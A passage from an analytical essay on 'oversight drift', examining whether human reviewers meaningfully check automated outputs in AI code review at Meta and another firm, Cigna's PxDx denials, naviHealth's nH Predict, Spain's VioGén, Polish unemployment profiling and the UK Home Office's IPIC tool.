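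Meta had a similar shortage of reviewers and set explicit conditions for skipping human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's RADAR system estimates how likely each change is to cause a failure, and for most types of change an AI reviewer also reads the code. RADAR excludes some areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls, and sends changes that fail a check to a person. Changes from one of Meta's AI coding tools qualify only if the set of instructions that produced them has gone 60 days without causing a production incident. Approved changes from bots also wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

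Meta's developers undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes for low risk, so we should expect lower rates even if its AI reviewer added nothing. The figures suggest that Meta is good at identifying safe changes, but they don't show that the AI reviews code as well as a person does.

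Meta has also relaxed the risk threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. A series of such steps could weaken oversight too, but someone has to change a setting each time, and Meta monitors reverts and incidents as it relaxes the threshold.

### Whether the code got worse

The company's quality figures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, and the share that they later reverted was flat or slightly lower. Developers reverted AI-authored pull requests less often than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

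He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-authored work more often. Within seven days of merging an AI-authored pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The difference between the two increases was statistically indistinguishable from zero at both seven and fourteen days.

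Reviewers did not review AI-authored code more lightly than other code either. It was no less likely to get a human review than comparable code without the label, and it drew about 9% more human comments. This is good evidence that reviewers did not trust the AI more than their colleagues. It cannot rule out a general decline in review, however, because it compares pull requests from the same month. If reviewers paid less attention to all code, the gap between the two groups would stay the same.

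A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. The test for follow-up fixes counted only fixes by the original author in the same repository within two weeks. Neither measure would detect a security hole that nobody has found, and both could miss a fault that a colleague repaired a month later. They also cannot show whether the team still understands its code. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so slower problems had little time to appear. He et al. therefore treat the results only as evidence against an acute collapse in quality.

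They estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, adoption had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. This could be a warning that developers were creating more bugs, but they may have been fixing old ones that they never had time for. Part of the difference may also come from AI tools writing titles that are easier to classify as fixes.

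Automated reviewers available during most of the period probably missed many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on past changes known to contain a bug. The best one, using a model from July 2026, identified the bug in 71.9% of the open-source cases. A reviewer using Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, identified it in 47.7%. AI reviewers did much worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. The company that He and colleagues studied may have used different tools from those tested.

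Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the bugs human reviewers would catch, so this doesn't establish that people would have done better. The best AI reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging, so it could catch some faults that the original review had missed. Adding an automated review to a human one could therefore be an improvement, even where replacing the human review would be risky.

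### Why the target could not show the shift

The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer. This measure counts a pull request that no person has read the same as one that a colleague spent an hour reviewing. The reviewer adds nothing to her own total during that hour and may delay a colleague's work. Output by this measure rose 2.3 times, beating the company's target, but the figure does not show how much of the review was human and how much automated.

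He and colleagues recommend tracking review waiting times, queue length, and revert or incident rates alongside the number of merges. The advice is sensible, but two of those measures would have been falsely reassuring at this company. In early 2026, overall waiting times were getting shorter and reverts were steady, although the share of pull requests with a written human comment had nearly halved.

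To see the change, managers would have needed to know the number and share of pull requests that received no human review, silent approval or substantive review, and how long each group waited. They could have calculated all of this from the company's ordinary pull-request history, but that history would not have shown how many of the silent approvers had read the code.

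## Insurance denials signed by doctors

A doctor's signature on an insurance denial, like a silent approval in code review, doesn't show whether anyone read the file. Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The patient then receives a letter with the doctor's name on it.

Former employees of the insurer Cigna said in 2023 news reports that doctors there signed denials without opening the patient's file. Journalists also reported that year that staff at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, could disagree with an algorithm's projection, but former employees said doing so often put their jobs at risk.

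### Batches of denials at Cigna

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), is a list of tests and treatments, each matched with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for it. When a claim arrives for a test the patient has already had, software checks the claim's procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they don't match, it sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. The software is rule-based, which means it applies a list that people wrote and doesn't learn from data.

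ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal records, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Three doctors together signed about 264,000 denials early that year. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of fifty took ten seconds.

A doctor who took more time would have had little more information, because the system didn't show the patient's records. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test was justified.

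Cigna wanted PxDx because reviewing claims for cheap tests had cost more than paying them, according to Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system. An ordinary medical denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, having until then paid every claim for it without review. The company estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review could easily have cost more than that.

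PxDx is therefore a poor example of oversight drift. The loan officers in the earlier example once examined files and gradually stopped, whereas Cigna designed PxDx so that doctors would not examine claims. Muney said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Another former official said the team suspected the idea was in a legal grey zone and asked Cigna's lawyers, who approved it. If these accounts are right, Cigna chose to decide claims by list while keeping the doctor's signature, which is closer to an unadmitted decision than to drift.

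Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It also said patients did not lose care, because the review came after treatment. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details.

ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the denial rate cannot be calculated from the 300,000 denials. Many of the denials may also have been correct under Cigna's policies. But fast approvals do not explain why doctors signed denials in batches, and a former Cigna executive said the company used to pay these claims.

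### A target for following the projection

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per person to provide the coverage, so they gain when care costs less. Several of these insurers used NaviHealth to manage post-acute care, which is the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay.

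The naviHealth algorithm, nH Predict, compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to project how many days the patient would need in a nursing home. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, ran the algorithm, collected the medical records and recommended either more care or a denial. A doctor at naviHealth made the final decision.

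Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, obtained documents that set out performance goals for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, the company told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023, it lowered the figure to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total just under 101 days.

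Suppose one of those ten patients needs intravenous antibiotics for 16 days after her projected discharge. An association of nursing homes described such a patient to the Senate. The case manager can recommend a longer stay, and the doctor can grant it, but the ten patients would then use 116 days. The case manager could meet her target only if the other nine left a total of 15 days early. It is easier to meet the target by recommending a denial. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital, so their shortened stays could presumably offset another patient's longer one.

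A conscientious case manager could also miss the target by chance. Suppose the projections are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. If she has 50 patients in a month, with an average projection of 17 days, she should expect a total of 850 days, with a standard deviation of about 57 days (8 × √50), or 6.7%. She would exceed the projection by more than 1% in about 44% of months even if she made no mistakes. The 1% target is therefore a poor test of one person's judgement, though it could be sensible for the whole company, because this variation nearly disappears across tens of thousands of patients.

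NaviHealth's spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, but Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisors held her to it personally. She said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Other former case managers also said they risked dismissal. Lynch's supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another case manager said she was told to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could restart its review.

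The performance goals that Ross and Herman describe applied to case managers, not to the doctors who made the final decision, so an auditor who looked only at the doctors could miss the goals' effect. A doctor relies heavily on the case manager to explain why a patient needs more time. If the case manager doesn't ask for more time, the doctor receives a recommendation that matches the projection. The doctor can still overrule both, but the case manager, who is best placed to give her a reason, has been penalised for giving one.

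Case managers said that when they did ask for more time, doctors refused most of their requests. In 2021, staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations for continued care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of this complaint and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

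UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and medical directors decide on denials using Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the target was one of several performance measures, and missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence for its effects comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous and at least one of them dismissed. Some found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. UnitedHealth's defence would be stronger if the company published how often its doctors granted stays beyond the projected date. Without that figure, a doctor's signature on each denial is compatible with either side's account.

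### What reversed appeals can show

Two patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the 90% error rate often mentioned in social media posts about the case to the allegation about appealed denials.

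If both figures are right, patients appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180 of those appeals. If every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The 90% figure cannot narrow this range, because patients who appeal are not a random sample.

The 0.2% appeal rate may not be about nH Predict. PBS reported the same rate for 49 million denials by US health insurers in 2021, so the complaint may have used a figure for insurers in general.

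The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has better data on a related decision, whether to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which are nursing homes that provide short-term medical care and therapy. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of admission requests. Patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For denials by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. The lawsuit is about when payment for a stay ends, so these data can't confirm its figure.

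Even with many more appeals, the overall error rate remains uncertain. The table shows two imaginary sets of 1,000 denials that both match HHS OIG's appeal and reversal rates.

| | 20% of denials wrong | 95% of denials wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 950 |
| Wrong denials appealed, all reversed | 171 | 171 |
| Correct denials appealed, none reversed | 9 | 9 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 95% | 95% |
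| Wrong denials that nobody appealed | 29 | 779 |

Patients appeal about 86% of the wrong denials and 1% of the correct ones in the first set, and 18% of each in the second. The real error rate is probably below 95%, because doctors and nursing homes help with appeals and are more likely to pursue strong cases. But people recovering from strokes and operations are unlikely to contest as many as 86% of wrong denials, so many probably go unchallenged. HHS OIG concludes only that some patients were wrongly denied care and that the reversals raise concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

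An appeal's result is also an imperfect test of the original decision. An insurer may reverse a denial because it has received new documents, or because paying costs less than arguing. An appeal can fail even when the denial was wrong. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost two appeals over her nursing-home stay before a judge ordered full payment.

Reversal rates also vary a lot between types of care. The American Hospital Association, summarising HHS OIG's companion report, gives 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. A rate for one type of care is therefore weak evidence about another. ProPublica reported that a House committee chair, writing to Cigna about PxDx, used a reversal rate of about 80% from other Cigna plans. Because the rate came from other plans, she argued only that patients might be paying wrongly if it was "at all illustrative".

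An insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will miss most of them when few people appeal. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 30,000 of its 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed 5% of those, Cigna would learn of 1,500. The other 28,500 would look like correct denials and count as savings. Many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than fight it, and some nursing-home patients are too ill to appeal.

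### The Senate investigation and the lawsuits

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, using more than 280,000 pages of company documents. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests.

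This ninefold rise doesn't show that nH Predict caused the denials. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the algorithm did not make admission decisions, and that a presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. The investigators called the data troubling whether the cause was software or human discretion. They also found minutes of a test in which another automated model had increased denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence the original reviewers had missed. If that was true, some of the extra denials may have been correct.

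In December 2022, according to another document, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases that patients were likely to appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Subcommittee suspected that the effort might focus on denials likely to be appealed rather than on wrongful denials generally. An insurer that did this would have fewer denials reversed on appeal, but patients who were unlikely to appeal would be no better off. The drop in reversals would therefore exaggerate the improvement in its decisions.

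The lawsuit has not yet established how much nH Predict influenced decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action alleging that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit".

In February 2025, a judge allowed the breach-of-contract claims to proceed. The March 2026 order granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests for documents and information, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these include requests about how the company built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors.

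In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for certifying a class, which would let them sue on behalf of many other patients. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence a year after the deadline for doing so. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over PxDx.

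### Rules on clinician review

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the individual patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees these insurers, told STAT that an algorithm may help predict the length of a patient's stay, but that insurers may not end payment based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. Insurers must also have a committee that governs how they review requests for care.

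The Subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing the clinician who makes the reassessment. CMS had also declined to make insurers report which software and people were involved in a decision, because it thought the benefit did not justify the effort.

States regulate much of the insurance outside Medicare Advantage. In 2023, Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" software output would have difficulty complying with state law. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and prohibits AI and other software from doing so. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial for lack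 of medical necessity individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

A rule that only doctors may deny claims would not by itself have stopped PxDx, because a doctor signed every denial. Arizona's requirement for individual review addresses batch signing more directly, but to enforce it a regulator still needs evidence of what the doctor did before signing.

### Who held the records

Cigna had records that would have revealed how PxDx worked. Its monthly scorecards listed the number of cases each doctor handled, which managers could have compared with the doctors' working hours. Its presentations gave the expected savings and appeals, and its designers knew that doctors didn't see patient files. A patient had only the denial letter. Even a state inspector with a thousand of these letters would have found a doctor's name on each one, which doesn't show whether the doctor had read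 the patient's file.

The most useful check on nH Predict would compare each patient's projected discharge date with the date payment stopped, and record whether the case manager had asked for more time. If payment usually stopped on or just after the projected date, even for patients whose notes showed they still needed care, the projection was probably determining when payment ended. Refused requests for more time would show whether staff had tried to override the projection, but not how many had given up asking.

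NaviHealth had the projections, the recommendations, the final decisions and the performance targets. Nursing homes had their own notes on each patient's condition. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the algorithm's findings with doctors and patients, but a lawyer for patients in Wisconsin said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. The outside contractors that decided appeals knew the results only for patients who had appealed. In December 2023, naviHealth told STAT that it did not know its own denial rates.

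CMS collected figures from every insurer, but not by type of care. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, which hid the ninefold rise for skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG has since recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor involved.

In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare for many of the missing numbers. They asked how many of its reviewers were doctors, how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage, and how long patients had stayed before their first notice. They did not ask how long the algorithm had projected those patients would stay, so to compare the two, they would have to find the projections in the internal records they also requested.

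## Public-sector risk scores that officials may change

Police officers, employment clerks and immigration caseworkers also work with software-generated scores or recommendations that they have some power to change. In Spain, a system called VioGén scores the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. In Poland, a scoring tool sorted unemployed people into three groups until 2019. In the United Kingdom, a Home Office tool called IPIC recommends which immigration cases staff should look at next.

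If officials rarely change a score, the software may in effect be making the decision, with officials approving it without scrutiny. They may also leave a score alone because it is good, because they supplied the answers that produced it, or because changing it would take time or expose them to blame. The reason matters because training clerks to think more independently does nothing if the rules prevent them from acting on what they think.

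### A risk score that Spanish police can raise

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a Spanish police officer asks her questions and enters the answers into the VioGén software. According to *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021), the officer enters them after gathering the evidence, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from 0 (no risk detected) to 4 (extreme). The officer then chooses protective measures.

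The VioGén risk level largely determines how the police protect a woman. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers discreetly check on her from time to time at the lowest levels, while at the highest they give her an alarm button. A level that is too low can therefore leave a woman without protection she needs, but officers can raise it by hand.

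Officers seem to have rarely changed the automatic score. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study that found they kept it in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, gives the same figure. Eticas concludes that, because protection depends on the score, the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

The 95% figure does not establish this, because it doesn't show how many of the scores officers kept were too low. The figure is also old, and AlgorithmWatch and Eticas may agree on it only because both rely on the same study.

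Another complication is that, as AlgorithmWatch describes it, officers can only raise scores. Suppose the software scores 50 women in 1,000 too low and another 50 too high. An officer who judged every case correctly but could only raise scores would change 50 and keep 95%. If the officer could also lower scores, they would change 100 and keep 90%. Officers may therefore have kept some scores they thought were too high.

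### Officers who help to produce the score

Unlike a Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials without seeing the patients' files, a Spanish officer has usually spoken to the woman and collected the evidence. The officer therefore has information that the software lacks, and some influence over the score before the software calculates it.

Suppose a woman says that her husband "sometimes" threatens her, and the form asks whether the threats are serious. The officer's answer may depend on whether they are worried about her or think she is exaggerating. If officers resolve doubtful answers this way, the score will contain much of their judgement, and they will have less reason to change it. In 1,000 cases, they might push 100 scores up through their answers and raise another 50 by hand. The log would show a 5% override rate, although the officers had affected 15% of the scores.

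This would make the 95% less alarming, but it is only a possibility, because nobody can tell from the share of unchanged scores how officers filled in the form. Influence over the answers is also a poor substitute for a usable override, because officers don't necessarily know how much each answer counts. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it uses a "simple algorithm" which gives more weight to items that studies have linked to repeated violence, but he declined to disclose the exact formula.

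*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says that in most cases officers relied on the score despite warning signs, which it calls automation bias. If that is right, it supports Eticas' conclusion much better than the 95% does. However, the paper takes the claim from another source and does not test it. It develops a standard vocabulary for describing AI risks and uses VioGén as a worked example. It also says that ambiguous questions and the timing of the questionnaire could make the score inaccurate, which is a reason for officers to look for warning signs.

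### Why it is hard to know whether the score is good

If VioGén's scores were nearly always right, officers would be right to keep them. This is hard to check, partly because a successful intervention makes the score look wrong. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) explains that, for tools that predict who will become a victim, such as VioGén, the data usually don't record what the police did. A woman they protected successfully therefore looks as if she had never been in much danger.

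Suppose 100 women get a high score, and 40 of them would be attacked again without protection. The police watch them closely, and only 10 are attacked. Another 100 women get a low score and occasional checks, and 10 of them are attacked. The rate of repeated violence is 10% in both groups, even though the software separated them correctly. An analyst who didn't know about the protection would think the score was worthless, and anyone who used these data to improve the formula would make it worse.

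The same problem affects any attempt to judge the officers. If an officer raises a score, the police protect the woman and she is then not attacked, no one can tell from the outcome whether the override prevented an attack or was unnecessary.

The score may also measure a different risk from the one an officer cares about. In the version that *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* analysed, the scale measured the risk of any further violence, regardless of how severe it was or how soon it came, rather than the risk that the man would kill the woman. An officer could agree that further violence was unlikely and still have good reason to fear a killing.

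That paper also found that the share of cases at each level hardly changed over five years. This is weak evidence against oversight drift, because the formula produces most of the levels and the shares could stay the same even if officers checked the levels much less carefully.

Outsiders have had little chance to settle these questions. Eticas says that from 2018 it repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free and confidential internal audit, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it. Eticas then reverse engineered the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit and had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked.

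Victims who know their scores could correct some of the errors by telling the officer why a low score is wrong. But only 35% of women knew their score, according to Eticas, and victims who spoke to The New York Times rarely knew what part the algorithm had played. Of the women Eticas interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén, but they may not be typical of all women in the system, and the problems were not necessarily wrong scores.

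In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about its effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The 95% figure therefore describes officers who used a much earlier version. A better formula would leave officers fewer errors to catch, but it wouldn't by itself make them better at catching the rest. To find out whether officers have improved, someone would have to repeat the count and this time also record which scores were too low.

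According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, VioGén will probably count as high-risk under the Act because police use it to assess whether a person will become a victim of crime, and possibly also because it affects who gets protection, a form of essential public assistance. It would then face stricter legal requirements, including the oversight requirement in Article 14.

The evidence for VioGén weakly suggests that officers trusted the score too much. Officers had the information and the formal power to disagree, and there is a second-hand report that they overlooked warning signs. But we don't know how much of their own judgement had already gone into the answers or how many of the scores they kept were wrong.

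### How blame affects an override

Officials may also keep a score because they fear the consequences of changing it. If something goes wrong, officials who followed the score can say that they used the system their employer gave them, but those who changed it have to defend a personal judgement to people who already know how the case ended.

This fear affects officials differently depending on which way they can move the score. Suppose a probation officer could lower a man's risk level from high to medium. If he does and the man then attacks someone, investigators will ask about the change first. If he leaves the level too high, the man lives under unnecessary restrictions, but there is no attack and probably no inquiry. The officer therefore has a reason to leave high scores alone even when he thinks they are wrong.

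A Spanish officer who raises a score is in a different position. He commits his colleagues to more work and may have to explain why. But if the woman is later killed, he would much rather have raised her score than left it low. An officer concerned mainly with avoiding blame for a death would raise every score he suspected was too low. Officers raised few scores, which suggests that they either had few doubts or expected the official score to protect them if they were wrong.

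This argument is based on incentives, not interviews with officers, so fear of blame remains a weak explanation for VioGén. A police force could test it by checking how often officers raise scores after newspapers report the killing of a woman with a low score. If officers raise many more scores although the new cases are no more serious than before, blame probably matters. Some of the increase could also come from officers learning to recognise danger, so the force would need to check whether the additional changes went to the women who needed them.

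Officials need a way to show later that an override was reasonable, even if they have been told that reasonable overrides will not be punished. A short note made at the time, with the evidence that led to the change, protects a careful official from being judged with hindsight. However, writing the note takes time, which can discourage overrides.

### Polish clerks and the three profiles

The Polish labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014 to distribute help for unemployed people, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how frontline staff at public employment offices gave each person a computer-based interview and then placed them in one of three categories. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers.

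HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, reports that an algorithm assigned each unemployed person a category based on their final score. The algorithm put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The category determined which help a person could apply for, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third and worst profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help. These people may have found it harder to get work, but accurately predicting that is not a good enough reason to give them less help, and it could be a reason to give them more.

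The rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, according to HIIG. Suppose a clerk thinks that a man in profile III would benefit from a welding course reserved for profile II. She can't simply offer him the course, because his profile decides whether he may apply. If she doesn't change his profile, she may have examined his case carefully and concluded that the rules give her no realistic way to help. A low rate of changes would then show mainly that the rules worked as written.

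The clerk could have influenced the profile during the interview, as a Spanish officer does the score when filling in the form. If she knew which answers led to profile III, she might have steered a person towards a different profile. This would help the person but leave an inaccurate description of his situation on file, and anyone who checked only changed profiles would miss it.

Satisfaction with the tool is not a convincing explanation either. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. These answers don't prove that the profiles were wrong, because a centre might call a correct profile useless if it told clerks nothing new, and a centre that wanted change might just have wanted different questions. But if staff had kept the profiles mainly because they found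 them good, we would expect more favourable answers.

The rules are therefore the best-supported explanation in Poland. The ministry openly linked the score to eligibility when it introduced the system, and the clerk's role was closer to interviewer than reviewer. This was not oversight drift, because job centres didn't gradually hand over a decision that clerks had been making with the tool's advice.

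People who disagreed with their profile had few good ways to challenge it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, found that profiling made the criteria for distributing help less clear, excluded many people from help and deprived them of a right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch reports that many people did complain through administrative law. That is a demanding route for someone who wants a place on a training course.

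Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court. His main objection was that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use, rather than leaving that to the government. This objection would have applied even if a clerk had carefully reviewed every profile, so a successful legal challenge to a scoring system is not necessarily evidence of rubber-stamping.

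The government decided to scrap the system, and its use ended in 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). This removed the barrier, which more training for clerks would not have done.

### Which immigration case to open next

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches Home Office records rather than scoring a person's answers in an interview. Each of its business rules includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, and IPIC then recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. Managers can narrow the results, which appear in order of priority. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

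Most of what the Home Office has said about this process appears in the *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system.

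If this description is accurate, caseworkers are in a better position than naviHealth's case managers, who had to keep patients' stays close to the algorithm's projection. The extra step also gives caseworkers a second chance to notice a mistake. But the Home Office gave the ICO's readers no figures showing how often caseworkers reject a recommendation, or whether they reject the right ones.

The Home Office also mainly described what IPIC is not used for. It said staff don't use IPIC when deciding applications to enter or stay in the country, removal directions, immigration bail or bail conditions. The person who had requested the information replied that it was still unclear which decisions IPIC did affect. The Home Office answered that many other processes exist and that it was entitled to take the request literally.

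Computer Weekly describes the software as recommending whether migrants should be deported, which seems to contradict the Home Office's account. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. If IPIC moves a case to the top of a list and the official who opens it starts the removal process, IPIC has made removal more likely without recommending it.

An accept or reject button also gives caseworkers no control over cases that IPIC leaves out. Suppose 1,000 people's records need attention and the rules find 700. A caseworker can reject any of the 700 that seem wrong, but IPIC doesn't show her the other 300. The Home Office says the programme saves staff from searching for the next suitable case, so staff may be less likely to find the 300 another way. Even a complete record of acceptances and rejections would not include these errors. Being left out could help one person by sparing them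 an enforcement visit, and harm another by delaying a decision they have been waiting for.

The Home Office checks its data and rules once a year using a random sample from a feature or business rule. This could reveal a rule that selects the wrong people. It would reveal caseworkers carelessly accepting recommendations only if the reviewer also looks at what they did with them.

In November 2024, the ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. It did so in a freedom of information decision about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its impact assessment and user guides. The ICO agreed that publishing them would probably help people to avoid immigration controls. It read the withheld material in full, but user guides don't show how carefully caseworkers follow them.

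Privacy International took the matter back to the ICO on 18 August 2025, this time under data protection law, in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool used in the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International argues that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they are told too little to challenge them. In the earlier case, the Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant.

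Both could be right about the facts, since a person can look at a recommendation without reviewing it adequately. The published evidence on IPIC doesn't show that caseworkers rarely disagree with its recommendations, and it doesn't yet favour any particular explanation of their behaviour. The ICO could ask for the share of recommendations that each team rejects, then have someone re-examine a sample of the accepted ones.

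### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

It could also ask how long it takes to accept a recommendation and how long it takes to reject one. Many systems let a reviewer accept with one click but require a written reason for rejecting. An organisation may require reasons to help it improve the rules and to discourage officials from rejecting recommendations out of carelessness or favouritism. But the requirement also means that rejecting a recommendation takes more time and effort than accepting it.

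If caseworkers must write a reason each time they reject a recommendation, every error they catch leaves them less time to find others. Suppose a caseworker has two hours to review 60 recommendations, 12 of which are wrong, and each written reason takes three minutes. If she rejects all 12, she spends 36 minutes writing, which leaves 84 seconds to read each case instead of two minutes. A colleague who accepts everything can spend the full two minutes on each case or finish early.

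Having to write three sentences to reject a recommendation matters most in doubtful cases. A caseworker who is certain that the recommendation is wrong will probably write them. If she is only fairly sure, it is easy to accept it and assume that somebody will catch the problem later. An organisation that studies only the rejections won't see this, because the reasons given will look careful and the doubtful cases will be among the acceptances, which have no written reasons.

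In IPIC, by contrast, accepting an action could take more work than rejecting it, because caseworkers have to enter accepted actions in another system. If rejecting took one click, a busy caseworker would have a reason to reject. An auditor therefore has to time how long each answer takes to complete, including any forms, second systems or conversations with a manager.

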